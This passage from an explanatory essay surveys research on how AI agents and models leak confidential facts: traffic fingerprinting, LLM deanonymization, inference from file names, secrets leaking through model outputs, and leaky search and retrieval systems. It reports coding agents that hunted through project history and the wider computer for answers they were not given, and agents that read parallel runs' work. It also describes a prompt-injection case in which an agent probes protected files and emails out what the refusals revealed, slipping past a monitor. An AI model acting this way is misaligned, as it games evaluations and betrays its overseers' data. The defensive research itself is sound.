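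The highest scores were for health insurance (0.98), being a military veteran (0.90) and employment (0.88). Some of these scores may reflect easy guessing, since most American adults have health insurance and few are veterans. Someone who guessed "insured" and "not a veteran" for everybody would do well without seeing any traffic. The invented users were also unusually revealing, because the language model had deliberately written the traits into their questions. The attacker still reached moderate scores on many traits that hadn't been deliberately included.

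The researchers tried two kinds of defence. One hides the real question among decoys. For example, an agent researching depression also researches yoga and sleep. Five decoys lowered the six measures of similarity between real and reconstructed prompts by 29% on average. A language model's overall rating of similarity fell the most, by 58%, and the grade for describing the same task fell by 27%, from 0.77 to 0.565. Decoys also made it harder to guess traits related to a person's work, but had no effect on guesses about behaviour. They require the agent to do several times as much browsing.

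The other defence is to visit fewer sites, relying on general sources such as Wikipedia or on what the model already knows. When the agent visited a tenth of the usual sites, the grade for the task fell to 0.61, while a language model's ratings of the quality of the agent's reports hardly changed (8.54 against 8.55). This looks like the better defence, since it saves work instead of adding it. It won't help if the answer exists only on a revealing site, so for those cases Jeong and colleagues recommend a virtual private network or an anonymity service, which hides the destinations from the local internet provider.

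### Recognizing agents and their users

Agents that run on a company's servers have recognizable traffic too, because they do more than send text. An agent that makes images typically sends a short description, pauses and then delivers a large file. One that searches the scientific literature makes a quick request and then sends a long summary. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system that learns these patterns. In 87% of cases, it correctly identified from encrypted traffic which of 50 agents a person was using.

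The choice of agent can be sensitive, since someone who regularly uses a diagnosis agent is probably either a doctor or worried about their health. Zhang and colleagues used the set of agents each person used to guess which of 12 broad occupational groups the person belonged to. For simulated users in jobs where language models are especially useful, the top three guesses included the right group 73.9% of the time. Across all occupations, the rate was 58.9%. Three different random guesses would include the right group 25% of the time.

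The team also tried the method on 49 real people, using their stated preferences among agents, and got 69.1%. With so few people, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points. The simulated users came from a database of occupations and their tasks, so they used agents suited to their jobs. Real people also use agents for hobbies, homework and helping other people with their problems.

AgentPrint's accuracy fell only slightly when the researchers added agents that were not in its training data. But ordinary software can behave much like an agent. In *Detecting Shadow AI*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested two simple rules for spotting agents on office computers by their behaviour. Both rules flagged every ordinary program they had built to behave like an agent.

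### Closed sets and familiar conditions

Each of these studies used its own data, which makes them hard to compare. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, September 2026) provides a shared dataset of 60,000 conversations with ten models, plus 2,838 runs in which teams of agents worked together on a task. The observer sees only the size, direction and time of each packet.

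| What the observer guesses | Options | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model is replying | 10 | 10% | 97.7% |
| Kind of request, from the reply's traffic | 6 | 16.7% | 67.4% |
| Task of a team of agents | 10 | 10% | 85–86% |

The paper's summary gives 76.7% for identifying the kind of request, but the detailed results support the lower figure. The six kinds are broad and include summarizing, writing code and solving mathematical problems. The classifier most often confused code with mathematics, since both produce long answers in steps. The length of the user's message was also a clue, because a request for a summary usually includes the text to summarize. The classifier was right 52% of the time from the user's message alone.

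Every guess in this benchmark is a choice from a fixed list that contains the right answer, but a real eavesdropper has no such list. People ask chatbots for things that fit none of the six categories, and a classifier that has to pick one will mislabel them, for example by calling a love letter code or mathematics. The same problem affects an observer who matches an exact file size against a collection that may not include the file. The observer in the benchmark also knows where each conversation starts and ends. The researchers ran small models on their own server, without the noise of a busy commercial service.

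Accuracy falls when conditions differ from those in training. When the researchers reworded the prompts without changing their meaning, accuracy at identifying the model dropped from 93.2% to 69.5%. A classifier trained on teams whose agents all talk to one another did much worse on teams that report to a central planner, and vice versa, with accuracy at identifying the team's task falling from 83% to 52%. An eavesdropper would therefore have to collect new training data whenever a provider changed its model or the way it sends replies. For a public service, that mostly means paying for a subscription and asking more questions, but it is much harder for a private system that the eavesdropper can't use.

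An observer who saw the traffic of just one agent in a team could still identify the team's task 67% to 78% of the time, depending on how the team was organized. When Pouryousef and colleagues removed every measure of packet size and data volume, the pattern of bursts and pauses was still enough to identify the task 54% to 59% of the time, more than five times the rate expected by chance. Padding every packet to the same size would leave that pattern in place, so a provider that wanted to hide what its customers' agents were doing would also have to disguise the timing of their traffic.

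## What does a language model add to these inferences?

A language model might combine a specialist's knowledge with the speed of software. Matthew Kluger could tell from document titles that a merger was coming because he specialized in mergers, but he was one lawyer reading one firm's files. The random forest at IBM could sort millions of files, but it needed a large set of labelled examples and could predict only whether a file was sensitive.

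A model's general knowledge of companies, languages and places may let it interpret file names without labelled examples. It can combine many weak clues with little effort per folder, and an agent can also look up missing information. Some of these advantages would only let an observer make more guesses, which threatens secrets that an expert could have worked out but never had time to look for. Others would make the guesses more accurate, which also threatens secrets that the expert would have missed.

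### Personal facts in Reddit comments

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab et al., 2023) tested whether language models could infer personal facts from Reddit comments. In one example, a commenter complains about an intersection where they always get stuck "waiting for a hook turn". GPT-4 correctly placed the commenter in Melbourne, a city known for this unusual way of turning.

The researchers spent about 112 hours reading 520 public profiles, containing 5,814 comments, and recording up to eight facts about each writer, such as age, income and location. They then gave the comments to nine models and asked each for its three best guesses at every fact. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. It was 240 times faster than the human labelling, which works out at just under half an hour, and cost about a hundredth as much.

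GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 62.5% for income to 97.8% for sex. Its 86% accuracy for location is more impressive than its accuracy for sex, because random guessing gets a person's sex right about half the time, whereas the model had to name a location without a list of options.

An answer counts as right in this study if it matches the researchers' own reading of the profile, since the users didn't supply the labels. The test left out any fact the researchers couldn't work out, so it had little chance to show a model noticing what people miss. The exception was 51 facts for which the researchers had needed the name of the forum where a comment appeared, such as "r/Houston", which is metadata much like a folder name. They hid the forum names from the models, but GPT-4 still inferred many of these facts from the comments alone.

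The models needed no labelled examples. On a standard test of guessing authors' traits, GPT-4 beat all the earlier methods, including many designed for one or two traits. Larger models also did better than smaller ones from the same family. On the Reddit profiles, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 51% and the largest 66%. This fits the idea behind V-information, that a more capable reader can get more usable information from the same text. All nine models date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones are much stronger.

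Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial tool that deletes names, places, dates and similar details. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%, which is still high for text with every detected place name removed. Accuracy fell by 41 percentage points for the facts that people had found easiest to infer, but by only 8 for the hardest, because those depended on subtler clues such as regional slang. A code name like "Heron" has a similar weakness because it leaves "valuation" and "NDA" visible.

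### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a model could identify a person, which is much harder than inferring their city. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. A model summarized each user's posts and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. The researchers then gave the summary to an agent with web search and asked it to identify the person.

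The agent named the right person in 226 cases, named the wrong one in 25, and gave up on the rest, for a recall of 67% and a precision of 90%. Each attempt cost \$1 to \$4 and took minutes, while the researchers estimate that a human investigator could need hours.

This result doesn't separate the model's contribution from the search engine's, so the team built a second system that used a fixed set of accounts instead of the web. A model first summarizes the useful facts in each person's posts. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and uses the embeddings to quickly find summaries with similar meanings. Language models then compare the 100 most similar candidates with the target and choose one or none. Finally, a model rates its confidence in each match, and the attacker discards the doubtful ones.

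The researchers used this system to look for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The table gives the share of people it found at two levels of precision.

| Method | Found at 90% precision | Found at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Similarity search alone | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then comparison by models | 54.2% | 45.1% |

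When the attacker could make very few mistakes, having models compare the candidates raised the share of people found about tenfold. Letting the final model reason for longer raised the share found at 99% precision from 36% to 45%. Both versions worked from the same profiles, so these are gains in accuracy. The older method is a weak comparison, though. The team adapted it from an attack on Netflix film ratings, and it used 332 fixed attributes, such as cities and programming languages, instead of free text.

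Another experiment used data closer to metadata. The team split Reddit users' posts about films into two sets, one from the largest film forum and one from smaller forums, and tried to match each user's two sets. The old and new methods both started from the same film titles, estimated ratings and dates. At 99% precision, the old method matched no users and the new one matched 2.8%. The new method worked better when a user's two sets had more films in common. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of users with only one film in common and 48.1% of those with at least ten.

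All of these people were probably easier to identify than someone who is trying to hide. The Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts, and the two halves of one person's Reddit history naturally resemble each other. The main tests also assumed that every target had a match somewhere among the candidates. If only a share π of targets do, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + \pi F + (1-\pi) W}$$

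where *T* is the share of people with a match whom the attacker identifies correctly, *F* is the share of them whom the attacker matches to the wrong account, and *W* is the share of people without a match for whom the attacker names somebody anyway.

From a test on Reddit accounts split by date, Lermen and colleagues estimate that the attack would still find at least 9% of matchable users at 90% precision even if only one target in 10,000 had a match. This requires *W* to be no more than about one in a million. But they measured *W* on just 5,000 accounts without a match, and a single wrong identification among those would have cut the estimated precision to about 4%. The estimate therefore relies, like McDonald and Bar Or's projections for rare topics, on a sample that had no false alarms but was too small to show how rare they are.

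Web search doesn't always help a model identify an author. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) asked an agent running on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, to identify who wrote each of 1,000 news articles. Using the web and its own knowledge, the agent listed 20 possible authors per article, and the list included the true author only 1.2% of the time. Lists of 100 names included the true author 21.1% of the time. When the researchers gave the agent a prepared database of journalists and their past articles, its lists of 20 included the true author 78.1% of the time. In the hardest version of the task, where the agent had neither a database nor a set of candidate authors, its final guesses were almost never right.

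The two results probably differ so much because some clues are easier to search for than others. A summary of someone's Hacker News posts can include their field, city and past employers, which a search engine can look up, but it can't look up a journalist's prose style. The Heron listing also offers little to search for, since "Heron" is an invented label and the other words are common to most deals. An agent that also knew the company's industry could search for rivals that were looking for a buyer. Those searches would leave a trail of visited sites like the ones Jeong and colleagues used to reconstruct research questions.

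The Reddit and Hacker News results apply to metadata only by analogy. The models in those studies read what people had written about their lives, often over hundreds of comments, while a folder listing contains a few dozen words that people chose as labels. The studies show that models can draw conclusions from small, scattered clues, but a listing may not contain enough clues.

### File names alone

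There appears to be no published controlled test in which a current model had to infer facts about the contents of ordinary office files from a listing alone. The nearest studies used older models, names chosen to be revealing, or computer code.

A language model may add little when a file's name states what the document is. For *Document Classification using File Names*, Li, Larson and Leach (2024) collected 1,500 PDFs with descriptive names, such as "The-Willow-Restaurant-Menu-0422.pdf", and trained small classifiers to sort them into 15 types. A random forest was right 95% of the time, or 99.6% if it could set aside up to a tenth of the files as too uncertain. On descriptive names from a large collection of web PDFs, the random forest scored 88%, while BERT, an early language model trained on the same examples, scored 83%.

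But many file names don't reveal the type of document. In a random sample of 1,198 PDFs from that collection, 548 belonged to one of the 15 types, and only 284 of those had a name that showed it. The other 264 had names like "12042023-NMPH.pdf", which was a job advertisement. A current model might recognize some of these from an abbreviation or a familiar numbering style, and it could also handle types of document that nobody had trained it on. Li and colleagues didn't test either possibility.

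*Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025), a study of malicious software, included a test in which language models saw only a file listing. Each listing had 200 to 500 files, including ten sensitive ones that the researchers had planted. Two open models from 2025 picked out 63% and 69% of the planted files without training for the task. They did best on a personal computer's files (78% and 83%) and worst on an industrial controller's (38% and 48%), where a harmless-looking settings file can be critical. The planted names included "Family_SSN_List.csv", which a keyword search would also find. A model that picked every file would have scored 100%, and the study doesn't report how many harmless files the models picked.

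The most careful test of names involves computer code. In *What File-Level Hits Hide in Bug Localization*, Chen, Lao and colleagues (2026) gave models a report of a software bug and 100 candidate files, and asked them to pick a file that the developers had changed to fix the bug. They trained two versions of the same 2024 model, one that saw only the report and each file's path and one that also saw the first 50 lines of code. They then replaced the names with meaningless codes, keeping each file's extension and its place in the folder structure.

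| What the model saw | Right with real names | Right with coded names |
|---|---|---|
| Names only | 55.7% | 0.3% |
| Names and 50 lines of code | 57.0% | 39.7% |

With real names, seeing the code barely helped. When the names were scrambled, the names-only model did no better than picking one of the 100 files at random, so the extensions and folder structure had been almost no use to it. Part of the drop could have occurred because the model had never seen scrambled names before, but a smaller names-only model trained on them still scored only about 3%.

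A metadata-only tier for software projects could therefore reveal much about what each file does. Office files are a harder case because programmers follow naming conventions more strictly than most office workers. The models also had the fault report to guide their search and had trained on thousands of solved examples. *Repository-Aware File Path Retrieval via Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which a specially trained model chose from a list of paths. For questions about PyTorch, a large software library, it picked exactly the right set of files about 48% of the time.

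Memory could explain some of these successes. The projects in such tests are public, so a model may have read the files, and even the fix, during training. Results from public code may therefore not carry over to a company's private folders. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) checks for memory by giving models a task's ID number and a few fragments of the problem description, without access to the project, and testing whether they can name the affected files.

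### What coding agents look at unasked

In the studies described so far, researchers gave the model its clues. Agents choose what to look at, and in 2026 researchers studying coding agents found that the agents used information the test designers hadn't thought of as data.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating*, gave nine models 20 hard programming tasks, three times each. Software projects keep a history of every change, and tests like these have sometimes left the finished solution in that history by mistake. Gui had removed it and cut off the network, so there was nothing to find, but nearly every model searched without being told to. When their attempts stalled, the models looked through the project's history for a later fix, then through its internal storage, and sometimes through the rest of the computer. They generally searched more on harder tasks, and only two of the 20 tasks led to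 no searching.

The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui used as a baseline. It did something similar on just one task, where it was reasonable to look at the installed software. Gui didn't test OpenAI's models. He thinks the other models he tested learned this behavior in training environments that had leaked answers, and he doesn't consider it a sign of intelligence.

Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) found something similar by accident in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*. They had two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, repeatedly improve a program that recognizes verses in recordings of Quran recitation. The runs were supposed to be independent, but they shared a version history, and an agent used it to read another run's work. Agents also saved notes addressed to "future runs". The researchers kept the runs separate in their second study.

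These agents were mostly looking for content, such as a finished solution, rather than drawing conclusions from names and dates. But a company that gives an agent a metadata-only tier has to decide which fields are harmless, and the agent may find a use for one of them that the company overlooked. A plausible example is the version number in Google Drive's older interface, which rises even after changes the user can't see. An agent that keeps notes could also carry its conclusion about Project Heron into a later session for a different employee.

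### Confident wrong guesses

A model that relies on file names will make mistakes when the names are wrong. Chen and colleagues tested this by swapping the names of the correct file and one other, while leaving the code in each file unchanged. The model could see the first 50 lines of each file, and they looked only at cases it had originally got right. When the other file was the model's second choice, the model chose the wrong file, which now had the correct file's name, 78% of the time. When the other file was picked at random from the list, it did so 63% of the time. Training on scrambled names cut these figures to 19% and 1%.

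Real names are rarely that misleading. When the researchers showed files under old names that the developers had since changed, accuracy fell by only 3.5 percentage points. Stronger models may also be harder to fool if they can check a file's contents. In a test where agents could search a project and open whole files, coded names sharply reduced GPT-4.1 mini's performance, while the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol held steady. An agent in a metadata-only tier can't open files, so even a very capable model has no way to discover that "Heron_valuation_v7_FINAL.xlsx" contains last year's seating plan.

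Asking the model for its evidence is only a partial safeguard. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) compared four language models that inferred facts from people's public traces and quoted the passages they relied on. The quotations were mostly accurate, but the answers didn't necessarily follow from them, because a model writes its answer and its citation together and nothing ensures that the citation supports the answer. A model could likewise quote the filename "Retention_pool_draft.docx" correctly and conclude that the company is about to be sold, when the company might only be trying to keep its engineers.

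Overconfidence does more harm when the event is rare, because most alarms are then false, as they were for the eavesdropper looking for a rare topic. Suppose a company has 10,000 folders, ten of which concern deals, and a model flags nine of the ten and 1% of the rest. That makes about 109 flagged folders, of which only 8% concern deals. If the model examines each folder separately, it has no information about how rare deals are at this company, so it may give 90% confidence for all 109. People connected with the 100 wrongly flagged folders could be harmed, for example if a manager took a wrong guess about redundancies or an illness as fact.

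### Accuracy, cost and scale

Language models make more accurate inferences from text than older software and are easier to set up. There is less evidence that they improve inference from names. A small classifier is about as good when a name contains an obvious keyword. Language models are likely to do better with abbreviations, unfamiliar languages and combinations of clues that nobody wrote a rule for.

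Most of a language model's proven advantage over a skilled person is lower cost. Lermen and colleagues say that their models used the same signals an investigator would recognize, but made looking for them cheaper. Kluger understood a merger agreement's title without AI. But different clues require different skilled people. Someone who knows about hook turns may not read Finnish, and someone who does both may know nothing about retention pools. One model can have all of this knowledge, so it may be more accurate than any single employee, even if it never outperforms the right specialist.

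Low cost can also make up for poor accuracy. At five minutes per folder, a person would need over 800 hours to check all 10,000 folders, but only about nine hours to check the 109 that the model flagged. An agent could make the second check instead, searching the web for signs of each suspected deal. At the \$1 to \$4 that Lermen's team paid per person, this would cost \$109 to \$436 in total. Zhang and Zhang's results suggest that many of the searches would find nothing useful. But an observer who wanted to trade on the information would need only one of the nine real deals to be worth more than the searches cost.

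## What leaks through refusals, search results and an assistant's own answers?

The software that enforces an access tier can unintentionally reveal facts through how it refuses requests, ranks search results or answers questions. Some of these leaks reach people who can't see that the protected file exists.

### Refusals

Suppose the company tries to hide the existence of the Project Heron folder by removing it from the agent's listings. If the agent tries to open the folder anyway, the server might return "permission denied" instead of the "file not found" it returns for folders that don't exist. That difference confirms that the folder exists. A refusal that gives a reason, such as "merger documents are restricted", also reveals what kind of files the folder holds.

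*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes how an agent could pass such a fact to an outsider. An attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, and the agent follows them and tries to open a protected system file. The server replies "permission denied", and the agent then sends an email saying that the file exists. A monitor that checks outgoing email for protected data would find none, because the agent never received any. One such fact may be of little use, but an attacker who had the agent try hundreds of likely names could build a list of what a company is protecting. This would work better for descriptive names such as "Redundancy_list_March.xlsx" than for code names such as "Project Heron", which are harder to guess.

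Chinaei proposes recording each refused call as an event that may influence later ones. Software between the agent and its tools marks the call after a refusal as possibly influenced by it and blocks that call. In the test, this stopped the email, which a simpler monitor let through, and the check took less than a millisecond. But the test covered only three hand-built scenarios, and only one involved a refusal. Chinaei has not yet run a large benchmark with leading models. He acknowledges that the rule will block some harmless calls that follow a refusal and miss some agents that wait before using what they learned.

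A server can avoid the problem by replying "not found" in both cases. As with refusals in query auditing, the reply is safe only if neither its wording nor its timing depends on the hidden data. PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, lets many users share a table while showing each of them only certain rows. To save time, it sometimes finds every row that matches a query and then removes the ones the user isn't allowed to see. A query that matches only hidden rows gets the same empty answer as one that matches nothing, but it takes slightly longer.

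Earlier researchers had used this delay to check whether a particular value was in the hidden rows. Espiritu and Cash (2026), in *Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control*, showed that it can also reveal values the attacker doesn't already suspect. In one test, they recovered 99.99% of a million hidden social security numbers, out of a billion possible ones, in about two and a half hours. In another, on 100,000 rows, they correctly matched every number to its owner's postcode and age in under an hour and a half. Reorganizing the database so that each search covers only the user's own rows can close the leak, but this doesn't work for every kind of permission rule.

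### Search rankings

A company can save space by keeping one search index for all its users, because many of them can read the same files. The search tool searches the whole index and then removes from the results any file the user isn't allowed to open. Büttcher and Clarke (2005) showed in *A Security Model for Full-Text File System Search in Multi-User Environments* that this can reveal words inside the removed files if the tool also ranks its results.

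Ranking formulas usually give more weight to rare words, since a file that contains "Heron" is more likely to be what someone wants than a file that contains "meeting". If *F* is the number of files in the index and *F*<sub>T</sub> is the number that contain the word T, a common weight is

$$w_T = \log_2 \frac{F}{F_T}$$

Suppose the company has 10,000 files. An employee saves a note that contains only the word "Heron" and then searches for that word. If no other file contains it, the word's weight is log<sub>2</sub>(10,000), or 13.3. If seven hidden board files also contain it, the weight is log<sub>2</sub>(10,000/8), or 10.3. The employee sees only their own note in either case, but its score is lower in the second, and they can use the score to work out how many hidden files contain the word. The tool therefore fails even data noninterference, the weaker standard that İleri and colleagues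 chose for their file system, because changing a word inside a hidden file changes what the employee sees.

Büttcher and Clarke showed that even when the scores are hidden, a user can estimate how many files contain a word from the order of the results, by comparing a file that contains the word with other files made for the purpose. With 2,000 such files, a user could place a true count of 11,000 between 10,990 and 11,111. In one of their examples, an industrial spy knows that a company is developing a chemical process and tracks how many files mention each likely compound. Eventually, the spy can tell from the counts which compounds the process uses. If the tool also accepts exact phrases of any length, a patient user could in principle reconstruct a whole file.

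The solution is to apply permissions before ranking, so that hidden files never affect the weights. In Büttcher and Clarke's tests, this made searches 54% to 74% slower for a user who could read every file. For a user who could read only a tenth of them, searches were 18% to 36% faster, because the tool had fewer files to rank.

Two decades later, Espiritu and Cash found the same weakness in current versions of Elasticsearch and OpenSearch, two widely used search programs. Earlier attacks could only check for words the attacker already had in mind. Espiritu and Cash found that features for completing half-typed searches let an attacker discover words nobody would guess, such as passwords. In a test with 100 hidden documents, they recovered all 2,875 distinct words and all 13,098 four-word phrases in about an hour. Recovering phrases required an optional index that speeds up suggestions as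 people type. The attacker also had to be able to add documents to the same collection and see the scores. The test took about six million queries, so limiting queries would slow an attacker considerably.

According to Espiritu and Cash, software makers have largely dismissed earlier warnings. The documentation for one popular search program mentions that scores may leak information, but states that the program's access rules prevent users from "viewing restricted documents". This is literally true, but an attacker can work out what the documents contain without viewing them.

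### Retrieval for language models

Many company assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the best matches to a language model's prompt. Some of these systems rank documents by comparing embeddings, so a document's score depends only on the document and the question. Hidden documents then don't change the scores of visible ones, but removing them after the search can still leak information. If the software takes the ten best matches and removes those the user may not open, an employee who searches for "sale of the company" and gets only three documents can conclude that seven hidden ones also matched.

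Research on these systems has focused on more direct leaks. *SoK* (2026), a review of their privacy risks, identifies two main ways a collection leaks. Confidential documents can be exposed to unauthorized colleagues, and personal or sensitive information can be exposed to the people who use the assistant. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes systems that check permissions during retrieval, including one that rechecks them at every step as it follows links between records. The survey notes that protections of this general kind commonly make a system slower, less useful or worse at finding documents.

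Checking the user's permissions may also not be enough. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) considers an assistant that drafts replies to email. The assistant may retrieve a document that its user is allowed to read but the recipient of the reply is not. Collaborative writing tools have the same problem, because one user's documents can influence text that everyone sees.

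### Traces of a secret in harmless answers

A company might let an assistant read a secret but instruct it not to reveal the secret to users. Several studies from 2026 found that even when a model follows such an instruction and never states the secret, its writing can contain traces of it.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that matched a given word, so random guessing would be right half the time. The secret word never appeared in a story, but its influence was sometimes obvious. When the secret was "violin", one model described a slender stringed instrument made of amber-coloured wood.

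A second version added an instruction for the writer to avoid any theme, image or word associated with the secret. The table shows how often the reader picked the right story in each version.

| Model | Instruction not to reveal the word | Instruction to avoid all associations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
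| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

The low scores in the last column also show leakage, because a reader who is wrong three-quarters of the time can be right three-quarters of the time by reversing every answer. The models had avoided the secret so thoroughly that its absence was noticeable. For example, when Opus had to avoid "patience", it wrote about a man who throws a plate at a wall and drives off at high speed. The stricter instruction did make the word much harder to name. Given up to 20 guesses per story, readers named it in 45 of 210 attempts under the first instruction and 2 of 210 under the second.

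Holtzman and West conclude that all seven models leak. Under the first instruction, the evidence is weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, whose scores were only a little below 50%. Each model's roughly 420 comparisons come from just 15 secret words, so a few unusual stories could shift a score by several points. When reading GPT-5.4's stories, Opus was right 43% of the time and DeepSeek 50%.

Leakage also depended on how much freedom the task gave the model. Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models tended to tell the same few jokes whatever the secret was. Opus told a joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. With five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 leaked clearly, at 71%. An assistant that fills in a standard form may therefore leak less than one that writes a speech.

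### Secret numbers

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* tested eight commercial models instructed to keep a number secret. All refused to reveal it when asked directly. The researchers then asked for harmless things, such as a list of random numbers, and trained another model to guess the secret number from the replies.

For two-digit secrets, the guesses were always right for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and nearly always right for several others. For four-digit secrets, they were right 82% of the time for Opus, the most exposed of the eight models, and 44% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked nothing measurable once the secret had four digits or more. These figures are the best case for the attacker, because the researchers reported whichever combination of request and guessing method worked best on each model.

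The researchers think the leak comes mainly from avoidance. A model that has to protect the number 47 tends to leave it out of its random lists, and the gap becomes visible over many lists. The attacker couldn't recover other numbers in the prompt that the model hadn't been told to protect. Recipes, quizzes and other open-ended writing revealed nothing detectable about the secret numbers.

If the offer price for Project Heron were 41 per share, an employee who couldn't open the valuation might still be able to ask an assistant that had read it for random two-digit numbers. But the attacker has to know how many digits the secret has, and the model has to have instructions to protect that particular value. A general instruction to be discreet doesn't create the same gap in the random numbers.

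The same study found that ordinary facts left fainter traces. The researchers gave Opus facts about a user, such as health conditions, and asked it to do routine writing tasks. A classifier trained on such writing detected 64% of the facts that had been in the prompt, but wrongly flagged 32% of those that hadn't. A model that simply read the text for signs of each fact detected 8% and wrongly flagged 2%. All the facts came from a single user's profile, so the rates could be quite different for other people.

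An attacker who manipulates an agent can do much better. In a further test, the researchers used instructions designed to make agents reveal a nine-digit social security number in disguised form. They recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 attempts with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, although neither agent revealed it when asked directly.

Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, found a similar leak in small models that anyone can download. From about 20 lists of random numbers per secret, they exactly recovered 24 of 50 four-digit PINs held by Qwen3-8B. They had first discarded every list that contained the PIN or a close variant of it. The attack requires a copy of the model, so it wouldn't work directly on a commercial assistant whose maker keeps the model private. It also recovered only one of six PINs from a second small model and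 none of six from a third.

The two studies disagree about whether stricter instructions help. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran an easier test in which the attacker chose between four PINs and no PIN, so a random guess would be right 20% of the time. The attacker was right 79% of the time under an ordinary secrecy instruction and 44% when the instruction warned of an audit for leaks. With Opus, by contrast, the attacker got 64% of the digits right under a long, emphatic confidentiality policy and only 5%, no better than chance, under a one-line request for privacy. Gemini 3.1 Pro leaked heavily under every wording. A company would therefore have to test its instruction on the model it uses.

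### Do more capable models leak more?

Some evidence suggests that leakage grows with capability, but it is uneven. In Holtzman and West's story test, the two smaller Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), leaked nothing detectable, while the 70-billion version scored 84%. In the Gemma family, the score rose from 59% at 4 billion parameters to 83–84% at both 12 billion and 27 billion. Holtzman and West suggest that larger models attend more closely to their instructions and write more varied text, which gives a secret more chances to influence the result.

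*LeakDojo* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested six attacks for extracting the documents behind retrieval-based assistants. Across fourteen models, those that followed instructions better tended to leak more. This is a different kind of leak, since the attacker wants the model to output the text itself.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* states that more capable models leak more, but its comparison of the eight commercial models is weak evidence for this. The comparison relates each model's position on a public leaderboard to how varied its random digits are, which is only an indirect sign of leakage. The link stops being statistically significant if either of two particular models is left out. A better test followed one open model, OLMo-3-32B-Think, through successive stages of training. An attacker's uncertainty about a two-digit secret would be 6.6 bits with no leakage.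 It was 2.9 bits at the first stage and 1.4 bits at the last.

Results for leading models also depend on the task, so one test can't establish that a model keeps secrets well in general. GPT-5.4's stories revealed little or nothing when it was told only not to reveal the word, but an attacker who saw its number lists correctly identified 99.5% of the digits in two-digit secrets.

### Information-flow control

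Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, keeps the label with the data as software copies or combines it, and restricts where labelled data may go. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that needs a secret key to upload a program to a server. Ordinary access control can only grant or refuse the key, whereas information-flow control could let the agent use the key for that server but stop it from sending the key anywhere else.

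Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, set out two rules for such a system. Suppose the company's labels are "public", "staff" and "board", from least to most secret, and write ℓ(*x*) for the label on *x*. Anything the agent makes from several sources takes the most secret label among them:

$$\ell(\text{output}) = \max\big(\ell(\text{source}_1), \dots, \ell(\text{source}_k)\big)$$

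The agent may then send content *c* to a destination *d* only if

$$\ell(c) \le \ell(d)$$

If the agent combines the Heron valuation with a staff newsletter, for example, the result has the label "board" and can't go to all staff.

This works well in an ordinary program, where software can track which inputs affected each value. Nobody can yet do this precisely inside a language model, because any part of the prompt might influence any part of the answer. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, the system therefore has to give every output the labels of all the inputs. Once the agent has read a board document, even its reply to a question about the canteen menu is labelled "board". As the agent reads more kinds of data, everything it writes ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful, a problem researchers call label explosion.

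Refusals create a gap in the opposite direction. A refused call returns no data to label, so an email saying that the protected file exists can be sent freely. Chinaei's record of refused calls is meant to fill this gap.

Shim and colleagues' own system, FlowSeal, deals with label explosion by allowing exceptions. Software outside the agent's model tracks which protected records the agent has read and intercepts everything the agent tries to send or share. If the labels would block a message to an unfamiliar recipient, a separate model compares the message with the protected records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". The attacker can't interact with this second model, and the agent can't skip the check.

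In one test, an attacker disguised requests for private information as ordinary work on a shared document. The FlowSeal defence reduced the share of sensitive items that leaked from 52.2% to 0.5%. With FlowSeal, at most 3.3% leaked under any attack in the study. Agents using it completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the other defences.

In another attack in the study, the attacker gave the agent a list of true and false facts about someone and asked it to delete the false ones. The agent wrote nothing secret, but the entries it left showed which facts were true. In a trial with real Gmail and Notion accounts, 34.7% of the sensitive items leaked this way under an earlier defence and none leaked under FlowSeal.

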